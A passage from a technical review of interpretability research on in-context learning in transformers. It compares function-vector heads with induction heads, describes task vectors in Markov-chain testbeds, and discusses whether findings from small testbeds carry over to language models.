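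| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

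The vector triggers the task but does not perform it. Its effect drops sharply when it is added at a late layer, which suggests that later layers must do the rest of the computation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this dependence in Gemma 2-2B on two abstract rules, ABA and ABB. When the prompt had no demonstrations, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Disabling nine heads that read out the answer cut these figures to 13% and 29%, even with the vector present. A testbed that forms a similar vector therefore matches only part of the computation unless it also uses the vector in a similar way.

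### A vector that doesn't depend on the query

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a closely related vector by a simpler method. They gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They then copied the activation at the last arrow from an intermediate layer and patched it into a prompt that contained only a new query, "Corn →". Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patched models kept about 80 to 90% of their normal few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without the patch.

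This experiment is relevant to the two readings of a gradient step in the regression example. If the models had only compared the query with each demonstration and combined the labels, the copied activation would have held either an answer suited to "Plum" or no answer yet, and neither would help with "Corn". But the activation worked for new queries, so it could have held something like regression weights or, as in Xie and colleagues' account, the identity of a task the model had learned in training. The result is evidence against pure copying on these tasks, but it does not decide between implicit gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

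Hendel and colleagues also patched a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another, and this single activation at the end of the prompt largely overrode the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms, LLaMA gave the "-ing" form with 95% accuracy. On two other pairs of tasks, its accuracy on the patched task was 77% and 78%.

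### Comparing the two kinds of heads

The heads that produce function vectors, or FV heads, attend mostly to the outputs in the demonstrations. Induction heads can do the same, but Yin and Steinhardt found that the two groups are mostly different heads. They compared the top 2% of heads by FV score with the top 2% by induction score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B). The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. FV heads were also in slightly deeper layers on average.

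The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly for FV score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some FV heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion, in which they removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top 2% by FV score, and then did the reverse. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads.

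They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task. They had used 26 other tasks to find the FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing FV heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

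Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. A testbed builder who calls both measures "in-context learning" could therefore match the wrong heads.

How the heads were selected may explain part of this pattern. The FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, so heads that score highly on some few-shot tasks are likely to matter on others. The induction score measures attention to repeated text, and Olsson and colleagues found that when induction heads formed, predictions improved mainly on repeated text. Selection does not explain why heads with high induction scores and low FV scores were almost unnecessary for few-shot tasks in the larger models. That finding is the strongest evidence against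 treating induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads as the Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores declined as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and continued to improve throughout training.

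Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn induction first and that it helps them learn a more effective mechanism, though some FV heads never had high induction scores. They also consider that FV heads may combine induction with something else, so that their attention only becomes more varied. This second explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing FV heads that show little induction behavior. A small testbed, or one with little training, might therefore have induction heads but not yet FV heads.

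### Why Crosbie and Shutova found the opposite

Crosbie and Shutova had concluded a year earlier that induction heads are essential to few-shot learning. They studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, an open model with 2,304 heads. In some of their tasks, a model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they did not. The patterns were repetition (XHXH), recursion (VDDD) and center-embedding (XBVBX). Another task used pairs of words, labeled "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was:

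| Task | Full model | 3% of heads removed, highest induction scores | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% of heads removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Center-embedding | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova tested ordinary classification tasks. In one, the model had to judge whether a sentence was subjective. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of ten demonstrations by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

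Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work to differences in metric and model scale, and to a confound. Metric and scale explain the difference from Olsson and colleagues, who measured the token-loss difference and had ablations only for small models. They don't explain the difference from Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models at least as large as any that Yin and Steinhardt studied. The remaining explanation is the confound, since Crosbie and Shutova's ablations did not exclude heads that also had high FV scores.

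However, the confound may not be enough to explain the large losses from removing 1% of heads. In the seven models with no overlap between the top 2% of each kind, removing the top 1% of induction heads removes the same heads with or without exclusion. The confound can therefore explain the losses only if Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B have more overlap than those seven models.

The attention block left the heads in place but prevented the final token from attending to the labels that followed earlier colons. FV heads also get much of their information from the demonstrations' labels, so the same block would disable them. The blocked-attention column is therefore weaker evidence for induction itself than it may appear.

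The choice of tasks could also contribute to the disagreement. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct answer is one of a few labels that already appear in the prompt, so copying can produce it. Yin and Steinhardt drew most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues, many of whose tasks have answers that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as the antonym of a new word. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiments while leaving the FV heads intact would show how much of the disagreement comes from overlap between induction heads and FV heads. Crosbie and Shutova note that their ablations cannot rule out that other mechanisms also matter.

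### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of heads also depends on how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares three designs at the 3-billion-parameter scale. The standard model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model started with four layers and grew to 36 through repeated duplication of a block of its middle layers. The looped model had 28 distinct layers but ran one eight-layer block twice, for 36 layers of computation. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

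Kapl and colleagues then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusion. In all three models, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

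The grown model's history may explain this. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them come from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Growth copied an early mechanism into later layers, where a standard model might have developed something else. Two models with the same size, data and outward abilities can therefore depend on induction heads to different degrees.

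These experiments also show that the token-loss difference doesn't detect damage that raises the loss equally at early and late tokens. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing some heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the difference is still 0.4, even though the model predicts both tokens worse. If removing other heads adds 0.2 only to the later loss, the difference falls to 0.2.

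Kapl and colleagues found roughly this contrast when they removed 9% of the heads. The damage from removing FV heads appeared early in the text and then leveled off, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with position. In the standard model, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. Induction heads therefore matter more for the improvement between early and late tokens, but not necessarily for predicting the late tokens.

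### Where in the prompt the task is encoded

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) seems at first to contradict the work on function vectors. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming its antonym. A probe could identify the task from the last token of the demonstrations with 100% accuracy. But replacing that token's activation with one from a different task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activation of the query's first token also failed.

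When Cheng and Zhang set the last demonstration token's activation to zero at one middle layer, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model did not depend on the information at that position. The other demonstrations evidently carried enough information to identify the task.

Replacing the activations of all the demonstrations' output tokens at the eighth layer worked much better for some pairs of tasks. For example, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalizing it in 94% of cases. But the average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%, and seven pairs reached 50%. Success depended heavily on the format of the answer, and adding a period after the capitalized word reduced the transfer to zero. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model encodes output templates spread across the demonstrations rather than an abstract task.

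Their single-position tests did not include the final token of the prompt, the position that matters most for function vectors. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. intervened there, after attention had gathered information from the demonstrations. The information could be spread across many positions early on and concentrated in one vector later.

Cheng and Zhang suggest instead that function vectors work because averaging captures the distributed information. But Todd and colleagues averaged over prompts, not positions, and Hendel and colleagues' method needs only one prompt. Researchers comparing a testbed with a language model need patching as well as probes to show that both networks use the task information at corresponding stages of computation.

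### Function vectors as a standard for testbeds

Finding induction heads in a testbed is weak evidence that it shares a language model's few-shot mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in language models of every size they tested with at least two layers. A testbed trained on sequences with repeated patterns is likely to form them too, whatever else it learns. The heads are therefore about as likely to appear whether or not the testbed shares the mechanism. The evidence is stronger if removing the heads damages few-shot behavior more than removing comparable parts chosen at random. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes this comparison in language models trained with and without extra induction data.

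FV heads are a better target for few-shot accuracy in larger models, but they do not all affect it in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for heads sensitive to the demonstrations' labels in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a numerical rule, such as labeling a pair A if its sum exceeds 7, from four labeled pairs. Some of the candidate heads supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

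In Pythia-410M on one type of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who only removed both groups together might conclude that these heads played no part, and a testbed without such heads would appear to match. The model's accuracy on this task was only 54.6% before any heads were removed, so the same balance may not hold on tasks it does well. The heads' roles also vary between tasks. Heads that suppressed correct answers on one of the rule tasks supported correct antonyms.

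Even when a function vector works well, its direction may reflect the form of the prompt more than the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Adding an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts to an open-ended prompt raised the probability of an opening bracket more than that of any other token.

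Todd and colleagues found that function vectors transferred to 20 other prompt templates, but these differed only in details such as prefixes and separators. The heads seem more stable than the vectors. Opiełka and colleagues identified the same FV heads when they patched activations from one prompt format into another. A comparison between a testbed and a language model should therefore cover how heads contribute in several formats, since a similar vector in one format could reflect only that format.

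Which mechanisms a testbed should reproduce depends on its purpose. A builder studying why late tokens are easier to predict than early ones has good reason to reproduce induction heads and to check that removing them has the same effect as in the language model. For few-shot accuracy in a model with several billion parameters, the evidence favors reproducing FV heads and the later layers that use their output. In a model with 70 million parameters, both kinds of heads matter about equally, and in a grown or looped model, induction heads deserve more emphasis than in a standard one. Small transformers trained on Markov chains can also form task vectors, so a testbed can include more than induction.

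Models of similar size don't necessarily share a mechanism either. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function vector (FV) scores in Llama 2 7B. Adding function vectors restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels in most of their models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

These experiments cover small open models, not current frontier models. The direct comparison of induction and FV heads covers models with up to 7 billion parameters, Crosbie and Shutova's ablations up to 20 billion, and the work on function vectors up to 72 billion. Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot results suggest that FV heads become more important as models grow, but Kapl and colleagues found effects of architecture that make it risky to extend that trend to much larger models of a different design.

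## Two circuits for the same predictions in Markov-chain models

Researchers can trace nearly every step of a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, but they can't yet do this for a language model. Such a network can form either an induction head or a task vector. Edelman and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained on these chains first predict from the frequencies of single states and then switch abruptly to an induction head. In the same year, Park and colleagues limited the number of chains in the training data and found that the networks could also memorize them. Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuits behind this behavior and found that two different ones can produce the same predictions.

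### Four ways to predict the next state

Gibson and colleagues drew K random Markov chains over ten states and kept them fixed throughout training. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and had up to 256 states. The network had one attention head and one MLP in each layer, and its activations were lists of 64 numbers. It could either memorize the K chains or learn to estimate any chain from the sequence it was given.

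To find out which it did, they compared its outputs with those of four Bayesian predictors:

| Predictor | What it counts in the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalizer | How often each state occurred | Uses those frequencies |
| Pair generalizer | Which states followed the current one | Uses those frequencies |
| Single-state memorizer | How often each state occurred | Infers which of the K chains is running, then uses its transition probabilities |
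| Pair memorizer | Which states followed which | Infers which of the K chains is running, then uses its transition probabilities |

Suppose the current state is 3, and state 7 accounts for 20 of the 100 states so far. State 3 has occurred eight times before, and 7 followed it five times. With the smoothed counts described earlier, the single-state generalizer gives 7 a probability of 21/110 ≈ 0.19, and the pair generalizer gives it 6/18 ≈ 0.33. A memorizer might assign a 99% probability to the sequence coming from a stored chain in which 7 follows 3 with probability 0.6. If the only other candidate chain gives 7 a probability of 0.1, the memorizer gives it 0.595.

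Memorizing needs much less context than generalizing. With 128 chains, the pair memorizer comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the pair generalizer needs about 10,000 to match it. But a memorizer has to store every chain, and it fails on chains that were not in its training data.

Early in training, the networks behaved like the single-state generalizer for almost any number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then moved to the single-state memorizer and gradually to the pair memorizer. With more chains, they switched abruptly to the pair generalizer. At intermediate numbers of chains, they later drifted toward the pair memorizer as training continued. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, a network would keep generalizing indefinitely.

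### Matching and pooling

The networks that behaved like the pair generalizer used a statistical induction head. As in the induction circuit described earlier, the first attention layer pairs each state with the one before it. The second finds all the pairs that begin with the current state and averages over them. This gives the frequencies of the states that followed, which the second MLP turns into a prediction.

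In the trained networks, the first MLP also re-encoded the pairs before the matching step. The standard induction head doesn't need this re-encoding, so even two networks with induction heads can have different circuits.

The networks that behaved like the pair memorizer began in the same way, but their second attention layer did no matching. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit an encoder-pool-decoder:

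1. The first attention layer again produces pairs of neighboring states.
2. The first MLP gives each pair a code.
3. The second attention layer averages the codes over the whole sequence. The average is the task vector.
4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the transition probabilities.

In symbols, the task vector after n states is

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

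and the prediction is ψ(sₙ, φ), where λ is the encoder and ψ the decoder.

The circuit needs an MLP as well as attention because the encoder has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB show why. If the code for a pair were the sum of a code for its first member and a code for its second, the two sequences would have the same average, because each letter comes first in the same number of pairs in both sequences, and second in the same number. If AA, AB, BA and BB each have a separate code, the average for the first sequence includes only the codes for AB and BA, while the second includes all four.

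### Telling the circuits apart from inside

Attention patterns alone separated the two circuits. Gibson and colleagues computed a matching score, the share of the second layer's attention that went to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. With ten states, evenly spread attention would score about 0.1, and they counted an induction head as present above 0.45. They also calculated the effective number of positions a layer attends to, which is 256 when attention is spread evenly over 256 positions. In the pair generalizer phase, the matching score was high and the second layer attended to few positions, while in the pair memorizer phase the score stayed low and attention remained broad.

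The researchers traced the circuits by replacing the information passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measuring how far the predictions moved. Networks that had generalized from 1,024 chains or memorized 32 kept much of their performance when restricted to the important connections. Networks that had memorized 64 or 128 chains did not, and needed many more connections, so the simple diagram of the memorizing circuit is incomplete for them.

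Patching gave more direct evidence about the task vector. In a network trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues recorded the second attention layer's output on one sequence and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the second sequence's current state. So the vector carried information about the chain, and the current state reached the decoder separately.

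An induction head should respond differently to the same patch. Suppose that in one sequence A usually leads to B, and C usually leads to A. If the sequence ends in A, the induction head's output already favors B, so the model should still favor B when that output is patched into a sequence ending in C. With a task vector, the model should favor A, because the decoder looks up what follows C. This resembles the difference between a gradient step, which summarizes the demonstrations before the query arrives, and linear copying, which needs the query first.

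### What sets the two thresholds

The threshold near 94 chains comes from competition between the two circuits. As one circuit improves, it leaves less error for the other to learn from, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains and different random seeds. Some developed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. Near the threshold, networks with the same architecture and the same kind of data can therefore learn different mechanisms.

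They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each circuit. When they cut the learning rate for attention to the previous state to a tenth, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the network which chain had produced each sequence, memorizing became easier and the threshold rose about tenfold.

The threshold near 7,000 is less certain because it comes from a fitted curve. The time from the start of generalization until memorization replaced it grew steeply with K, and the curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at a K of about 7,000. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorized gives about 5,000. The threshold seems to depend mainly on the decoder. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the corresponding threshold about tenfold, while changing the encoder's depth made almost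 no difference.

Gibson and colleagues also developed a theory of why the induction head appears abruptly. Attending to the previous state and matching each help little without the other, so both grow slowly until they are strong enough to work together, and then the loss drops sharply. The theory predicts a delay proportional to N/log N when the sequence length is fixed at N during training. This prediction held in simplified networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, but failed with rotary position signals, which the main network uses. A result from one version of a testbed may therefore not hold in another version, and is even less certain to hold in a language model.

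### The same phases without an induction head

Gibson and colleagues built a counterexample to the apparent link between behavior and circuit, in which the pair generalizer had an induction head and the pair memorizer had a task vector. Their network has no attention, so it cannot form an induction head. It receives neighboring pairs directly, encodes each one, averages the codes and decodes the result.

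With few training chains, this network memorized them, even when its task vector was long enough to hold the whole table of transition probabilities. With enough chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, its loss on both familiar and new chains approached that of the pair generalizer, the best possible predictor for new chains. The required length makes sense because ten states have 10 × 10 transition probabilities.

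They then returned to the full transformer and forced its second attention layer to attend evenly to all positions throughout training, which made matching impossible. Once its activations had about 100 numbers, this transformer also went through all four phases. We therefore cannot infer from the pattern of phases whether a network generalizes with an induction head or with a task vector, even though the pattern covers many stages of training and many values of K and so is a much more detailed behavioral match than a single accuracy curve.

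One could object that a network forced to attend evenly is artificial. An unrestricted transformer may nearly always learn an induction head, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that a task vector generalizes only under much stronger conditions. If so, optimal predictions on new chains are still reasonable evidence for an induction head. The strength of this evidence also depends on the network's capacity. The main network's activations had only 64 numbers, too few to hold a full table of transitions, so its good generalization pointed toward matching. The same behavior in a wider network would be weaker evidence for it.

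This capacity argument is hard to apply to language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible transitions, far too many for one activation to store separately. But the tasks in few-shot prompts are much more structured than random tables, and a short vector may be enough to specify them.

Choosing prompts more carefully might not distinguish the two circuits. In their ideal forms, both depend only on the current state and on how often each pair of states has occurred, so they can compute the same function. Real networks only approximate that function, and the two circuits might make different errors on unusual sequences, but an experimenter would first have to know which errors each circuit makes to tell them apart this way.

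Behavior did distinguish memorizing from generalizing. A memorizer does well on the training chains and badly on new ones, and no network can beat the pair generalizer on the training chains without memorizing something about them. This may be the more important distinction for someone who wants to know whether a model will handle a new task, and testing it requires no access to the weights.

### Predicting a network without opening it

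How far can a purely behavioral account go? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training with a formula that has only three fitted parameters. They used three testbeds: linear regression, classification, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the mix of types. In each, the formula treats the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. The weights come from

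log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in training loss. ΔK^β measures how much more complex the memorizer is, based on how far its code and data can be compressed. The fitted parameters are α, β and γ.

The generalizer has an early advantage because it is simpler, but evidence for the memorizer accumulates as training continues. If the complexity term is 5 and the loss term is 2, the memorizer's log odds are 2 − 5 = −3 and its weight is about 5%. Once the loss term grows to 8, the log odds are 3 and the weight is about 95%. This shift explains why generalization can appear and then fade. More training tasks make the memorizer more complex, so the shift happens later.

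Across 72 combinations of network width, context length and task size, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs on average and agreed with 92% of the classification outputs. Park and colleagues had also described outputs as mixtures of predictors, but they fitted the weights separately for each amount of training and number of tasks. That approach would need more than 900 parameters for many of the settings that Wurgaft and colleagues studied.

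Even so, the formula doesn't show which mechanism the network uses. Suppose the memorizer gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, the generalizer gives it 0.5 and the network gives it 0.7. The network may contain two circuits whose outputs it averages, or one circuit that produces 0.7 directly. Wurgaft and colleagues say they do not explain how a transformer weighs the two solutions. Their urn network has only one layer and never forms an induction head, yet its generalization also fades, so fading can't be taken as a sign that another circuit is replacing an induction head.

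The formula also gives the same answer for every network with the same number of tasks and training steps, so it would miss the split that Gibson and colleagues found at 94 chains, where the random seed determined which circuit formed. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks and did not test Markov chains, so its accuracy on Markov chains is unknown. A builder can use the formula to predict when a testbed is likely to generalize, but someone planning an ablation would still have to examine the network's circuits.

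### Networks that learn in context with little or no task vector

Testbeds outside Markov chains often have weaker task vectors, even when they learn well from demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports experiments on small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression with six-dimensional inputs. Copying an activation from a prompt with demonstrations into one without them gave a three-layer network a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The activation therefore contained information about the task, but the network did better when it had the demonstrations in its prompt.

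Deeper networks did not form clearer vectors. With more layers, the information seemed to spread out, and in eight-layer networks a copied activation was almost useless, even though the networks learned well in context. This may be because a deep network can solve the regression afresh for each query, which makes a stored intermediate summary less necessary. The vectors were often clearest just before extra demonstrations stopped helping, sometimes after only about four, and became noisier as more demonstrations were added.

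The prompt format also mattered. Usable vectors appeared when inputs and labels alternated after a special opening token, but not when a separator, like the arrow in "Apple → Red", stood between each input and its label. In language models, however, Hendel and colleagues found task vectors at the final arrow. A language model may have learned from text that an answer follows an arrow, whereas in a testbed with a fixed format the separator gives the network no new information.

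An additional training loss made the vectors much stronger. During training, the network's activation at a chosen layer is inserted into a prompt that contains only a query, and the loss penalizes errors on that query. Eight-layer networks trained this way did about as well with the vector alone as with the demonstrations, if the chosen layer was not among the earliest. On ordinary few-shot prompts, they did about as well as networks trained without the extra loss. Two networks can therefore perform similarly on ordinary prompts even when only one has a usable task vector.

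The networks did differ on unusual prompts. In a task with a simple arithmetic rule, those with strong vectors performed much better when the rule changed at the sixth demonstration. Vectors also improved results in two formal-language testbeds, the GINC documents discussed earlier and RegBench, where 100 artificial grammars determine which tokens may come next. On RegBench, the extra loss improved few-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with the vector alone much more, and it made the network more resistant to random labels.

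The extra loss helps a builder who wants a testbed to resemble a language model, because it produces a vector that works like those in language models. But the vector forms only because the training objective required it, so its presence is poor evidence that the two networks arrived at the same mechanism. The same is true of a signature that the builder has tuned the data to produce.

### How much one vector can carry

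A theory from regression testbeds predicts a specific limit on task vectors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as a single demonstration made by adding up the real ones with different weights. They derived this for transformers with linear attention, on problems where each label is itself a list of numbers. If the combined demonstration has input x̄ and label ȳ, the network's prediction for a query q is proportional to

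ȳ(x̄·q)

so every prediction points in the direction of ȳ, whatever the query.

Such a predictor can't learn to swap two different things. Suppose one demonstration maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another maps (0, 1) to (1, 0). Averaging them gives the combined demonstration (0.5, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.5). For the query (1, 0), the prediction is proportional to (0.25, 0.25), which favors neither answer. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can map x to y and y back to x only if y equals x or −x.

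They then tested two-way tasks in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The first three columns give accuracy with a task vector and no demonstrations:

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Vector, both directions | Demonstrations, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
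| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Antonyms | n/a | n/a | 73% | 83% |
| Copying a letter | n/a | n/a | 98% | 100% |

The vectors failed on most two-way tasks but worked for copying, where y = x, and for antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as y = −x. With letters, the model usually gave the right letter but did not reliably choose between uppercase and lowercase. These failures are better evidence for a link between the testbed and the language model than another shared success would be, because the theory predicted that the vectors would fail on tasks the model could do from demonstrations.

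A task vector might instead select a task the model already knows from training, which would also explain these results. Copying and finding antonyms are familiar tasks, while switching the case of whatever letter appears is not. To tell the two explanations apart, one could train the model until it switches case easily, then extract a new vector. The new vector should work if vectors select known tasks, but should still fail if they act as a single demonstration.

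In language models, too, the vector matches a single demonstration only approximately. In the linear testbed, the vector's performance followed the same trend as that of one demonstration. In Llama-13B, a vector reached 85% on linguistic tasks, compared with 56% for one real demonstration, though the two were about equal on knowledge tasks. A combination of ten demonstrations may well be more informative than any one of them, but a language model's later layers also contribute knowledge that the regression network lacks.

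Unlike *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues found vectors at the separators. The architecture may explain the disagreement, since their networks used linear attention and explicit position signals, while the networks in the other paper used softmax attention without position signals. The separators did not make Dong and colleagues' networks more accurate, however, so a network can form a task vector that contributes little to its accuracy. According to their theory, the vectors at these positions help only when training randomly deletes tokens, because they serve as backup copies.

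### Is a testbed's task vector a function vector?

Task vectors in Gibson and colleagues' memorizing networks respond to patching much as those in language models do. Patching one into a different prompt changes the task the network performs on that prompt's query. Hendel and colleagues found the same in LLaMA when they overrode one task with another. In both cases, earlier parts of the network combine evidence about the task, and later parts apply the task to the query. The attention patterns are less alike, since the testbed averages over all positions, whereas FV heads attend mostly to the labels of demonstrations. But a label in a few-shot prompt may already carry information about its input, so attending to labels could amount to averaging over demonstrations.

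The content of the vectors is harder to compare. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders on the vectors of memorizing networks. When K was small enough, the vectors encoded which chain was probably generating the sequence better than they encoded the pair counts. Such a vector identifies a task the network already knows. In the generalizing circuit, the vector must carry enough information about the transitions themselves to predict chains the network has never seen. The patching test counts both as task vectors, even though only the second kind can describe a new task.

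It is unclear which of these is closer to what language models do. Most of the tasks that Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues used, such as antonyms and capitals, were familiar from ordinary text, so a catalog entry would be enough. The failures on two-way tasks would be expected with either a catalog or a single combined demonstration. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors can also depend on the format of the prompt, which a Markov-chain testbed with only one format cannot reproduce.

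A more direct comparison would use tasks that a language model cannot have seen, such as random pairings of invented words. To work for new queries about the same pairs, a vector from one such prompt would have to encode the pairs themselves, so its accuracy should fall as the number of pairs grows. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified network, the corresponding limit was about 100 numbers for 100 transition probabilities.

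## Carrying testbed data and findings into language model training

Researchers can also test a testbed by adding its artificial data to a language model's training text, or by checking whether a finding from it holds when they train a much larger network. These tests provide a third kind of evidence, in addition to matching behavior and matching circuits. For example, if a small network learns few-shot tasks from repeated sequences by forming induction heads, and language models learn such tasks in the same way, then adding repeated sequences to ordinary training text should give a language model stronger induction heads and better few-shot performance.

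### Copying snippets in ordinary text

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz tested this with Bi-Induct, which puts a short snippet before some of the natural training examples. The share of examples with a snippet started at half and fell steadily to zero. For some models, each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on the Pile, a public text collection, for about 20 tokens per parameter. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

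In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two to three layers earlier and were slightly more numerous in models trained with snippets. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text instead had the earliest and highest peaks. It also had 12 layers whose best head had a positive induction score, compared with 6 for the model trained on forward snippets. The abstract's claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity therefore holds only for the smaller models. Reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backward.

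Sabry and Belz measured accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks with three demonstrations, and on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks (the function probes) with ten. They also measured perplexity, a score for prediction error on unseen text, where lower is better:

| Measure | Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | Natural text | 22.7% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| Standard benchmarks | With forward snippets | 21.9% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
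| Function probes | Natural text | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| Function probes | With forward snippets | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| Perplexity | Natural text | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity | With forward snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

The similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that the models are alike, because the scores were close to chance. The largest natural-text model scored 27.7% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 49.8% on Winogrande, where chance is 50%. Differences were easier to detect on the function probes. On capitalizing a word, for example, the largest natural-text model scored 54.8% and its forward-snippet counterpart 33.4%. At that size, reversed and mixed snippets led to about the same average score as forward ones.

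### Visible and load-bearing circuits

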